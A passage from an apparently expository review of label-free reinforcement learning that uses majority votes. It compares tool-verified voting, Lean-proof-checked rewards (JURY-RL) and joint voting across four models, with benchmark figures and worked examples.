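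Those word probabilities are a useful second signal. They predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.90 on scatter plots, against 0.80 for agreement, and 0.91 against 0.83 on stacked bars. These two chart types also had most of the concentrated errors, so a high vote share with unusually low word probabilities may be a sign that the majority is wrong. Combining the signals predicted correctness better than word probabilities alone on all three models, but Khanbayov and Kurban needed gold answers to fit the combination.

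A chart generator such as RENDEQ can also replace hand labelling, since it supplies an exact answer with every question. A developer could use it to find the chart types where the majority answer is often wrong before training on unlabelled charts. Whether the results would carry over to real charts is untested.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) looks for signs of collapse before reinforcement learning starts, by measuring how strongly training on one question affects the others. In its theory, collapse occurs above a critical number of questions that is roughly proportional to 1/λ², where λ is the strength of this coupling. Halving the coupling would allow about four times as many questions before collapse. Measurements on the untrained model could rank runs by their risk of collapse, although the predictions were poorly calibrated. The theory also implies that a model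 that starts out confident never collapses, but its confident answers may still be wrong.

### Running code to check the answers

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) used gold labels to mask the wrong majority labels during GRPO training. Accuracy stayed stable with the mask but deteriorated quickly without it. Identifying wrong labels without an answer key requires evidence from outside the vote. He et al. suggest looking for that evidence in tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding one. In their experiments, training with a reward based on such checks kept improving the model without the usual collapse.

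Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, add a check of this kind to TTRL.

1. The model writes 64 rollouts for a question.
2. A second model, usually the small Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, writes a short Python program for each rollout that recomputes the answer.
3. If the program's output matches the rollout's answer, that rollout gets five votes instead of one.
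4. The answer with the most votes becomes the label, and GRPO proceeds as usual.

If 40 leads 25 by three votes to two on the Henry problem, and one of the rollouts ending in 25 passes the check, 25 wins by six votes to three. If a rollout ending in 40 also passes by mistake, 40 wins by seven votes to six.

The method beat TTRL in all 15 combinations of five models and three benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 15.8% to 20.8% on AIME 2024 (a gain of one and a half questions), from 48.9% to 50.9% on AMC and from 73.0% to 74.6% on MATH-500. On logic puzzles, an exact solver did the checking. TTRL lowered a small Qwen model's accuracy on these puzzles from 52.1% to 48.6%, while the checked vote raised it from 52.1% to 78.5%.

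Liao and colleagues found that the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty. They rank MATH-500 as the easiest of the three benchmarks and AIME 2024 as the hardest. The check changed the label on 12.9% of MATH-500 questions, 10.8% of AMC questions and 5.4% of AIME questions, so it changed the smallest share of labels where the vote was wrong most often. This is perhaps because extra votes can't help a right answer that appears in no rollout. Within MATH-500, the gain over TTRL was 0.2 points on the two easiest levels and 2.0 to 2.3 points on the other three.

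Passing the check is weak evidence that a rollout is right. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, only 39% of the rollouts that passed were right, and about half of the right ones passed. This explains why giving verified rollouts extra votes worked better than discarding the others. With a 0.5-billion-parameter checker, a small Qwen model's average score was 14.3%, compared with 15.7% for TTRL. The checker often just copied the rollout's answer into a print statement.

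Every question keeps its label under this method, but with 64 rollouts it used 61% more tokens than TTRL. With 16 rollouts, it reached 20.0% on AIME using 60% fewer tokens than TTRL with 64. The token comparison doesn't include TTRL with 16 rollouts, which might have saved nearly as many.

Code would help less with charts. It can redo the arithmetic, but it has to use the values the model read from the chart, so an answer calculated from a misread bar would still pass.

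### Proving the voted answer

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) requires a proof, as well as agreement, before giving the majority reward. One model translates the question and the most common answer among eight rollouts into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. A second model checks that the translation is faithful, and a third tries up to 16 times to prove the answer. If an attempt succeeds, the rollouts with that answer earn the usual majority reward.

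If none succeeds, a fallback reward applies. Let α be the leading answer's vote share and c a constant, set to 0.01. Each rollout with the leading answer gets −cα(1 − α), and each of the others gets

α(z − z̄) + cα²,

where z is the fraction of the other losing rollouts that share its answer and z̄ is the average of z. With a 4-3-1 split, the rewards are −0.0025 for the leader, 0.086 for the runner-up and −0.25 for the single vote. GRPO scales these to advantages of −0.02, 0.84 and −2.42. The fallback therefore barely penalises the unproved leader and mainly promotes the runner-up. The runner-up is usually wrong as well when the leader is, because 78% to 85% of the groups with a wrong majority contained no right answer at all.

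Treated as a filter, the proof step retained 53% of the leading answers at the start of Qwen2.5-7B's training on MATH and 71% after 400 steps. About 84.5% of the proved answers matched the gold label, compared with 51% of all leading answers at the start. The remaining errors come from faulty translations, since Lean accepts only valid proofs of the statement it receives.

The table gives average accuracy on nine benchmarks, five of them in mathematics. In the third column, questions without a proof have no effect on training. In the fifth column, each label is a single answer from Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger model, with no vote or proof.

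| Model | Majority reward | Proved answers only | JURY-RL | Labels from a 72B model | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 32.6% | 33.5% | 35.4% | 35.1% | 35.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 30.9% | 30.6% | 31.9% | 32.0% | 31.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4% | 43.2% | 43.9% | 41.8% | 43.9% |

JURY-RL roughly matched gold labels overall, but gold labels were 1.5 points better for Qwen2.5-7B on the mathematics benchmarks. Copying a larger model's answers did about as well as JURY-RL on the two smaller models, which matters because JURY-RL also relies on larger models, using three with 32 billion parameters each.

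One of the paper's comparisons also casts doubt on small differences. Chen and colleagues tested a version that rewards the leading answer whether or not the proof succeeds. By their formula, this is ordinary majority voting, yet it scored 34.2% on Qwen2.5-7B, 7 points below the majority-vote run. Unless the two runs differed in some other way, chance variation between runs is larger than any gain in the table.

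Proofs initially tripled the time per training step, from about 100 to 300 seconds, though the system stores its results and gets faster as answers recur. The translator produced a valid Lean statement for 95% of MATH-500 problems but only 67% of the harder AIME 2025 problems. For a chart, the translation would have to include the values in the image, which are what the model gets wrong.

### Votes from four different models

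Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom of the Crowd*, take their evidence from other models' votes, which don't need to be translated into code or proofs. They jointly trained four models of similar size from different developers: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, InternLM3-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B and GLM-4-9B. Each model answers a question 16 times, and the method weights that model's votes by the share of those 16 answers that match its most frequent one. All four models then train on the winning answer with GRPO.

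The weighting favours confident models, which is risky when those models are wrong. Suppose one model gives the same wrong answer 12 times out of 16, while each of the other three gives the right answer five times and otherwise makes scattered errors. The right answer has 15 votes to 12, but the weighted totals are about 4.7 and 9, so the wrong answer wins. On average the weights still helped, raising the accuracy of the four trained models' joint vote from 49.6% to 50.9%.

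After joint training on 700 MATH problems, each of the four models averaged 0.2 to 1.5 points higher across four benchmarks than the same model trained separately with TTRL. The difference was larger for the models' joint vote, which scored 48.7% before training, 48.1% after separate training and 50.9% after joint training.

Yuan and colleagues explain the benefit by assuming that the models' biases are independent and average out to zero. Ding found that GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 often chose the same wrong option, which is evidence against full independence.

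The joint vote discards no questions, and whether it saves compute depends on how many of the models a developer wants. Four separate TTRL runs would need 256 rollouts per question, compared with 64 for the joint vote. A developer who wants only one model still has to run and train the other three, and Yuan and colleagues used 16 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each.

Four models could correct a chart misreading only if they didn't all make it. In Khanbayov and Kurban's data, concentrated errors came mainly from scatter plots and stacked bars, but the paper doesn't report how often different models gave the same wrong answer to the same chart.
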